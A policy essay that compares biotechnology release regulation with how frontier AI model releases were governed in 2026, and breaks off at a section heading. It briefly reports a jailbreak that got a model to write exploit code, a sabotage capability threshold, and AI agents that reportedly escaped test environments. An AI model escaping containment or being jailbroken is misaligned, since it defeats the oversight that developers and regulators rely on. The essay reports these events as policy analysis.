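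Critics object that the scientists framed the question too narrowly. The organisers confined the meeting to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Nearly everyone with a say was a scientist, and many wanted to do the experiments, so they mostly discussed how to proceed rather than who should decide whether the experiments went ahead. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* (2018) describes the meeting's broader implications as still controversial. A meeting of less than four days, however, could hardly have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering.

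Some members of the public got a say afterwards. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents heard evidence. The panel let the work resume with a few extra safeguards.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards while removing "red tape" for low-risk research. The current guidelines apply only to work with recombinant or synthetic DNA, so they do not cover work with an unmodified virus, however dangerous. The draft policy would also cover natural agents that cause human disease. Every four years, each institution would need NIH to approve its written promise to comply.

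### Product or process

Crop regulators have argued for decades about the same question of what should trigger a review. Under a process-based rule, review depends on how an organism was made, while under a product-based rule it depends on the organism's traits and how people will use it.

In 1990 the European Union chose to regulate organisms by the process used to make them, and required authorisation before anyone released a genetically modified organism. The United States leaned towards regulating by the characteristics of the product. Its 1986 Coordinated Framework divided biotechnology among existing agencies and laws, with the USDA responsible for plant pests, the EPA for pesticides, and the FDA for food and drugs.

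The argument for product-based rules is that identical plants carry identical risks. Breeders have long used radiation to cause random mutations in seeds, usually with little regulation, so it would be odd to review a gene-edited plant strictly if it had the same DNA as a radiation-bred one. The argument for process-based rules is that a regulator can apply them without knowing in advance which traits are dangerous. A developer always knows which technique it used, but a list of risky traits may omit a dangerous one.

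American regulation has always depended partly on how a product was made. Under USDA's older rules, an engineered plant generally needed a permit if its developer had used genetic material from a plant pest, such as a bacterium that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into plants. A developer who instead shot the same gene into the plant on tiny metal particles could often avoid review.

In 2020 USDA replaced this system with the SECURE rule, under which it no longer assessed every new engineered variety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology*. The rule exempted some plants whose changes conventional breeding could also have produced. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the rule, in part because USDA had not analysed conflicting scientific evidence about that exemption, according to Beveridge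 & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. The court let earlier decisions stand, partly because USDA had already exempted at least 99 plants.

APHIS, USDA's plant and animal health service, announced that the department had gone back to its older rules, including a process through which developers ask whether a plant is regulated. The old text returned to the federal code in June 2025 (PolicyRisk, *Court Ruling Sends Gene-Engineered Organism Rules Back in Time*, 2025).

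Meanwhile, Europe moved towards the approach the American court had rejected. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants counted as genetically modified organisms. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a new regulation on genomic techniques that splits these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law will treat them much like ordinary crops, according to *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026) from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment. National authorities will check that a plant belongs in this category, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). Plants with larger changes, and those made to tolerate weedkillers, stay under stricter rules.

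The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only after a two-year implementation period (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* describes the regulation as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics instead of how they were made. The shift is incomplete because the special rules still apply only to plants made with particular techniques.

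The breeding comparison measures how unusual a genetic change is, but not whether the plant will spread. Conventional breeders can also produce an invasive grass. For a release that may be irreversible, a better trigger for review would be whether the organism can survive and breed outside the field, and whether it has wild relatives nearby.

### The AquAdvantage salmon

The AquAdvantage salmon, the first genetically engineered animal the FDA approved as food, took about two decades to get through review. It is an Atlantic salmon with added DNA that makes it grow faster. According to Mongabay's *Campaigners celebrate as firm making first ever GMO fish ceases operations* (2024), the company AquaBounty promised that the fish would reach market size in half the time other farmed salmon take.

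| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980s | Researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland develop the technology |
| 1995 | AquaBounty begins the FDA process |
| November 2015 | The FDA approves the salmon |
| 2017 | First sales, in Canada |
| November 2020 | A federal court orders the FDA to redo part of its environmental analysis |
| 2021 | First American sales |
| September 2024 | The FDA completes the new analysis |
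| December 2024 | AquaBounty announces the closure of its last farm |

The FDA had no law written for engineered animals, so it treated the added DNA as a new animal drug. That let the agency demand evidence and withhold approval, but drug reviewers do not usually have to consider what happens if the product escapes into the wild.

AquaBounty reduced this risk by raising only female, triploid fish in tanks on land, as FDA's *Amended Environmental Assessment for Production of AquAdvantage Salmon* (2024) specifies. Triploid fish have three sets of chromosomes instead of two and are almost always sterile. Suppose that a farm raises a million fish, one in 1,000 escapes, and, independently, one in 100 is fertile. About ten fertile fish would then get out. Ten faulty pills can harm at most ten people, but these fish could reproduce, so making the fish triploid may not be enough without the tanks.

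The court nevertheless found that the FDA's approval did not comply with environmental law (Agri-Pulse, *GE salmon company AquaBounty shuts down operations*). The agency published a draft of its new analysis in November 2022 and held a public meeting that December (FDA, *Summary Responses to Public Comments*). In 2024, three months before AquaBounty shut down operations, the agency again found no significant environmental impact (FDA, *Amended Finding of No Significant Impact*).

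Approval was only one of the company's problems. Walmart, Costco, Whole Foods and Trader Joe's had all said that they would not sell the salmon (University of Washington, 2025). The salmon's opponents were therefore wrong to see the closure as proof that the fish could not be sold successfully in compliance with environmental law. The route to approval also remains open to others, since in April 2025 the FDA approved a pig edited to resist a serious viral disease.

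AquaBounty (2024) announced that it would cull all its remaining fish over the next several weeks. It could eliminate them completely, which is unusual for an engineered organism, because they were still in tanks.

### Gene drives and the World Health Organization's stages

Developers intend gene-drive mosquitoes to spread. An animal passes an ordinary gene to about half of its offspring but a gene drive to nearly all of them, so the drive can become common even if it does not help the mosquito. Researchers hope to use drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa.

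The World Health Organization's guidance on modified mosquitoes, revised in 2021, has four phases modelled on clinical trials:

| Phase | Where | Main question | Can researchers still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | Indoor cages | Does the modification work and last? | Yes |
| 2. Confined | Large outdoor cages, or an isolated site such as an island | How do the mosquitoes behave in more natural conditions? | Yes in cages, perhaps not on an island |
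| 3. Open release | Trial areas of increasing size | Do people get less malaria? | Not reliably with a gene drive |
| 4. Wide use | Whole regions | Do the benefits last, and do harms appear? | Not reliably with a gene drive |

In a drug trial, researchers decide how many people enter each phase. With a gene drive, they decide only how many mosquitoes to release. Suppose that a drive passes to every offspring of a carrier and does not handicap the mosquito. Let q be the share of gene copies without the drive. With random mating, a mosquito has two such copies with probability q², and only these mosquitoes pass on a copy without the drive. So q becomes q² in the next generation, and after n generations it is

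q^(2ⁿ)

A drive that starts in 1% of gene copies reaches 72% after seven generations (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). A release one-tenth the size starts the drive in 0.1% of copies, and it reaches 64% after ten generations. The smaller release delays the spread by about three generations, which could be only a few months. A real drive may spread more slowly, because carriers are often less healthy and mosquitoes can evolve resistance, and a very small release may die out by chance. But researchers cannot count on any of this to keep a trial small.

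Approving the first open release of such a drive is therefore already close to approving its wide use. Regulators have to rely on cage trials much more than they rely on phase 1 results for a drug, yet cage trials cannot show how the loss of a mosquito species would affect the animals that eat it, or whether another species would take its place.

Changing the organism at each stage is safer than relying on limiting how many are released. Researchers can release sterile males first, then fertile males without a gene drive, and only later mosquitoes that carry one. Some have also proposed drives that run out after a few generations, or that spread only once they are common. Authorities could bring the second kind back below the level it needs to spread by releasing enough ordinary mosquitoes.

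### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, an international research consortium, followed this kind of sequence in Burkina Faso. It released sterile modified male mosquitoes in 2019. Its next strain was fertile and produced mostly male offspring, which do not bite, but it had no gene drive.

In July 2025 two national agencies authorised a release of these males, and an ethics committee approved it. Target Malaria says the villages at the field sites had also agreed. On 11 August the researchers released about 16,000 of them in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025).

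A week later, the authorities sealed the project's facilities. The research ministry announced that it had halted all of Target Malaria's activities in the country and would destroy the remaining samples (APAnews, *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*). A national coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. Officials used insecticide against the released males, and the suspension disrupted the plans of scientists working on modified mosquitoes in Uganda (Nakkazi, 2025, *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research*).

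The suspended project had permission from regulators, an ethics committee and the villages, but it evidently lacked secure support from the national government and some of the public. Its suspension is not evidence that the mosquitoes were dangerous. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that campaigners describe the risks of gene drives vividly but not the risks of doing nothing. The complaint is fair, given how many victims malaria has, but people can understand the harm malaria does and still want a say in an experiment on their surroundings.

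The modification had no gene drive, so it should have faded from the wild population even if some males escaped the insecticide. If the first release had included a gene drive, the modification might have kept spreading even after the government withdrew its permission seven days later.

### Stopping some research before it starts

Organisms that could spread on their own after an accident may need a first review before laboratory work begins. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a virus or other biological agent new or stronger properties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order came the day before a 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect, and institutions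 that had prepared for that policy did not know what to do with their current projects.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to make an agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Research that might meet this description needs a risk-benefit assessment and a recommendation from a single independent review body, normally within 90 days. A scientist who unexpectedly finds that a project may qualify as dangerous must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report such work can lead to a loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

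Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one focuses on possible consequences. A list is easy to apply but misses new agents. A rule about consequences can cover them, but someone has to predict an experiment's result before doing it. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation find the new policy's wording vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

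The researcher who wants the grant makes the first prediction about whether the project is dangerous. The review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. If it picks them at random, a false declaration has at least a 75% chance of not being audited, although the university and the funding agency also check.

The policy also has the limits of the 1976 guidelines. It only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar controls, and according to its text, stopping all dangerous work would take a new law. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. Until they do and the review process exists, potentially dangerous projects remain suspended, including any that reviewers would eventually clear.

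### Screening DNA orders

Another checkpoint is the purchase of synthetic DNA, when manufacturers can check whether the customer is legitimate and whether the order contains a sequence of concern. American screening guidance was voluntary when first issued in 2010 and later became a condition of research funding, but the May 2025 executive order left its future uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

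The White House issued a policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its main terms. From October 2027, when the policy is fully in force, recipients of federal life-science funding may buy DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory.

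The largest improvement is that someone other than the supplier will check the screening. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mainly vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will now set standards and verify the screening systems, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.

Privately funded buyers are still exempt. A supplier that serves only them saves money by not screening, and a customer who intends harm would presumably look for such a supplier. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and others in an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Responsible manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since it would impose the same cost on their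 competitors. Bills are pending in both houses of Congress.

Customers can also order nucleic acids from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American rules could spread screening to other countries if foreign suppliers had to comply to sell in the United States. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

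### Mirror life

Some scientists want to rule out mirror life before anybody can make it. Many biological molecules have a "handedness", like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions. Mirror life would be made of the opposite versions. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years, and that some have warned of catastrophic risks to human health and ecosystems. A group of 38 scientists raised the alarm, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*.

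Staged testing would be a poor way to find out whether the fears about mirror organisms are right, because the first stage would require making one. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes how individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, may lead to better medicines. The case for banning whole organisms does not depend on a precise estimate of the risk. If researchers can get most of the benefit from molecules, a ban would sacrifice little even if the fears turn out to be wrong.

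It is harder to decide where molecular research should stop. Each step towards a mirror cell may be useful and harmless by itself, but a rule that applies only to the finished organism would come too late. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) finds a similar problem with artificial cells, which range from simple mixtures that cannot reproduce to systems with a genome. It recommends judging them by their properties and intended use instead of conventional biological categories, and identifies the timing of oversight as a weakness.

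The July 2026 American policy already classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous research, so the work cannot receive federal funding. The 1974 pause worked with even less legal force, but few laboratories could do the experiments at the time. A voluntary ban would be much less reliable in 30 years if many more laboratories could build a mirror cell by then.

### Deciding on releases that cannot be undone

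These cases support making the main decision at the last point when a refusal would still be effective. For salmon kept in a tank, that can be the sale of the fish. For a gene drive it is the first open release, and for a mirror organism it is some step before the organism exists. When review comes earlier, regulators know less and will stop some useful work. Earlier review should therefore apply only to the few organisms that could persist and spread, and it should become less strict as evidence comes in, as it did after Asilomar.

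Regulators should require a reversible version first where one would work. A sterile or self-limiting mosquito may need repeated releases and cost more than a gene drive, but its developer can stop releasing it. If only a self-sustaining version would work, the developer should have to show, with evidence from closed trials, how it would contain or counteract the organism.

The applicant and the regulator also cannot consent on behalf of everyone the organism may reach. Individual consent is impossible, so somebody has to choose whose agreement counts. In 2016 voters in the Florida Keys voted on a proposed trial of engineered mosquitoes. About 58% of voters across the county supported it, but about 65% of those in Key Haven, the proposed trial site, opposed it. The company later held its first releases in other parts of the Keys. That compromise was possible because its mosquitoes were self-limiting.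 A gene drive released elsewhere could still have spread to Key Haven, so a developer would need agreement from the whole region the drive might reach, including neighbouring countries.

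## How frontier AI releases are decided in 2026

As of early December 2026, an American company generally doesn't need official permission to release a frontier model, whereas releasing an engineered mosquito requires permission almost everywhere. The company decides whether to release the model after tests that it mostly chooses itself. Governments can test the model early if the company gives them access, and the European Union can restrict a model once it is on the market. Even so, in June the US government used powers written to control exports to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

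### What developers promise

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which work like stage gates. A company names a dangerous capability, tests whether a new model has it, and promises stronger safeguards if it does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks of this kind. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans |
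|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use one | Filters on dangerous requests, vetted access for exempt users, and security against theft of the model |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace one of the few world-class specialists that a well-funded team would need | Similar protection for more uses, and advice to policymakers |
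| Sabotage | Plausibly use its access to important systems to make a later catastrophe more likely | Reports on the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Much stronger security, logs of all critical development work, and outside review |

Doubling the pace means two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, a model's effective scale grows by a factor of 9 (3 × 3). At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

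It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it clearly leads the field, but does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. That worry is reasonable,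 but if every developer uses the same argument, none of them will stop. Anthropic's preferred solution is for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety case.

For now, Anthropic's experts write a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve it. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. The reviewers' comments may arrive after the board has seen the report.

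Anthropic can also change the policy, and issued five versions between February and July 2026. The board must approve each change, and Anthropic publishes it. An aircraft maker, by contrast, normally works to the rules in force on the day it applied.

### Staged access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. One was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it.

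Access to Mythos Preview and its successors widened in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who got access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, mostly ones that build or maintain important software |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5, which has strong safeguards; trusted partners, to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

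By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The steps look like the phases of a drug trial, but they serve a different purpose. Early access gave the first users of Mythos time to repair their software before attackers had a similar model, whereas the first volunteers in a drug trial take a risk so that researchers can learn whether the drug is safe for others. Whether early access protects everyone else depends on how fast the repairs reach ordinary computers.

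Early access also gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors, so it matters who chooses them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the US government worried about one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, because of its links to China.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that gave the government a role before AI models are released. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

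The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can use it to find out whether a model in development is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners who will get the model early. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days run before the release to these partners, not the public release. The order doesn't specify the time between the two releases.

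The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers may decline to take part, and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards. It also recommends that the government publish the criteria for trusted partners.

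The secrecy of the benchmark is probably a bigger problem than having the same body set and apply it. It is not unusual for a regulator to do both, as the FAA does, but anyone can read and criticise the FAA's requirements. An advantage of secrecy is that a company cannot easily adjust a model to stay just below the threshold, but the company also cannot plan for the review as an aircraft maker can.

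The framework is not classified, but the White House has not published it. In early August an official said the agencies had finished it on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The official would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but other developers, foreign governments and the public could not check what they had asked for.

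### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

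The government acted on a report that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and every model the company tried could write the same code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic had much to gain from this result, and the government did not publish its own assessment.

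Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. They found none, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Under the rule of three used in clinical trials, if testers spent 3,000 hours without success, the true rate could still be as high as one discovery per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 users of similar skill who each tried for an hour might find ten. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, so it also monitors how people use the model.

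The restrictions ended quickly. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 99% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 malicious ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. These false rejections are a nuisance for programmers and hinder people trying to repair software.

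Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft of a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Governments have no agreed standard for when to act, so the scale could prevent a repeat of the June dispute. But the companies drafting it have a commercial interest in rating most jailbreaks as minor.

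### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. One, under a section of a 2018 law, permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), these powers had never before been used to impose a worldwide restriction covering every foreign person.

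Using a model also probably does not count as exporting it. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

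The government's best reply is that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. People can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

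On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the controls. The government lifted them a week later, so the courts may never rule on them.

The FAA grounds aircraft under a law written for the purpose and publishes its reasons. The Commerce Department instead sent a confidential letter that, by Anthropic's account, did not detail the security concern. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process and a technical basis. The company would benefit from more predictable treatment, but a transparent process would also help others judge whether the government's decision was right.

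### A voluntary delay for GPT-5.6

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited release on 26 June.

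OpenAI called its decision voluntary (Fortune, 2026) and a "short-term step" (The National, 2026). After more government testing, the company released the models to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had cleared the release: "No such permission is required or granted."

That is legally correct, because the June order does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models. But this clause limits only what agencies can do under that part of the order, and the Commerce Department had used a different law against Anthropic. According to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the department acted.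 OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that refusing could harm its business. A request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product has some of the force of an approval regime, but without written criteria, a deadline or a right of appeal.

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most of the American testing. During the GPT-5.6 review, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

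These testers have one advantage over drug regulators. With access to a model, a government laboratory can run its own experiments within days, while the FDA can reanalyse a company's trial but can hardly repeat it. However, neither institute can forbid a release, and both depend on agreements with the companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early American agreements covered only Anthropic and OpenAI and did not require anyone to publish the results.

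In 2026 the American and British governments also disagreed over who should see new models first. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the British institute before release. It dropped this request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

A second tester, like a second drug trial, is most useful when its methods differ from the first's. If the two institutes test differently, excluding the British one would have made the United States somewhat less safe too, though fewer people would have had access to a sensitive model.

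None of this testing became compulsory in the autumn. A September accord at the White House could not create a legal duty without Congress, and on the same day senators blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory. In October the president's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, but such reports help only after something has gone wrong. Proposals for binding approval have continued.

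### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

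The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments.

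American state laws use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵

operations. It would face the stricter duties in Europe but would not count as a frontier model in California. Like the weight of a nanomaterial, computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to the danger. The NSA's benchmark measures a dangerous capability directly, which is better in principle, but only for one kind of danger.

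### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. The report is due by the day of release, so the state may first see it when people are already using the model. No official can refuse or delay the release. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

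SB 53 is stronger than a voluntary code because it legally requires developers to follow their frameworks. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic also addresses the state's requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy, so California may not be able to enforce the promises in that policy.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends California's law as a way to collect evidence while nobody yet knows what the right rules are. It argues that companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design the safeguards and then checks what they disclose. EPA had similar hopes for its voluntary nanomaterials programme, but California can compel developers to report. The report accepts that the state still needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure it hears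 about serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the act much closer to California's law. Developers will have to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, but they will not need the state's permission to release a model.

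A violation in California carries a penalty of at most $1 million, while the maximum European fine for a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. A company that cared only about money, and thought it was equally likely to be caught in either place, would therefore give far more weight to the European rules.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have gone further than any law requires by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential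 information and ask for delays.

These evaluators, like Boeing's representatives, see much more than an outsider can. Unlike the representatives, they can also tell the public what they find. But they work at the companies' invitation, which the companies can presumably withdraw, and no regulator has to act on what they report.

### How each instrument works

The state laws do not fit any of the four kinds of norm used so far. They require disclosure, so developers must publish information but still decide whether to release a model. The Commerce Department's directive was a form of approval, since Anthropic needed a licence, but no rule specified the tests required to get one. California requires evidence but has no veto. The European Union comes closest to combining a veto with required evidence, but the Commission can usually act only after a model has reached the public.

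| Instrument | Kind of norm | Main source of evidence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Voluntary code | The developer | The developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary code | Government tests, if the developer gives access | The developer |
| American and British government testing | Voluntary code | Government tests, if the developer gives access | The developer |
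| Commerce Department directive, June 2026 | Approval without specified tests | Whatever the government receives | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Notification, with duties to test and report | The developer, and the Commission's own evaluations | The Commission, mainly after release |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Disclosure | The developer | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary code | Outside evaluators | The developer |

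## Which lessons transfer to frontier AI

Whether governments should make developers pass specified tests before releasing a frontier model depends partly on how closely AI resembles the products for which approval has worked. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval has been workable for medicines because the regulator can identify the product and the firm responsible for it, tests can measure most of the likely harms, the regulator can observe development and testing, and it is hard to sell much without permission.

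| Condition | Medicines | Aircraft | Nanomaterials | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | Good: a molecule | Good, except for heavily changed designs | Poor: size, shape and coating vary | Poor: customers can alter a model |
| Identifiable firm | Good | Good | Mixed: many firms in long supply chains | Good for developers, poor for firms that modify models |
| Harms that tests can measure | Good for common harms | Good for hardware, poor for software | Mixed: some methods needed changes | Fair for a few capabilities, poor for the rest |
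| Visible development and testing | Good | Good | Poor without compulsory registers | Fair for large training runs, poor for tests and internal use |
| Enforceable limits | Good | Good | Mixed | Fair for models on the developer's own servers, poor for open weights |

On most of these conditions, frontier AI is closer to nanomaterials than to medicines or aircraft. The main exception is that only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and regulators know who they are.

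### Models that change after review

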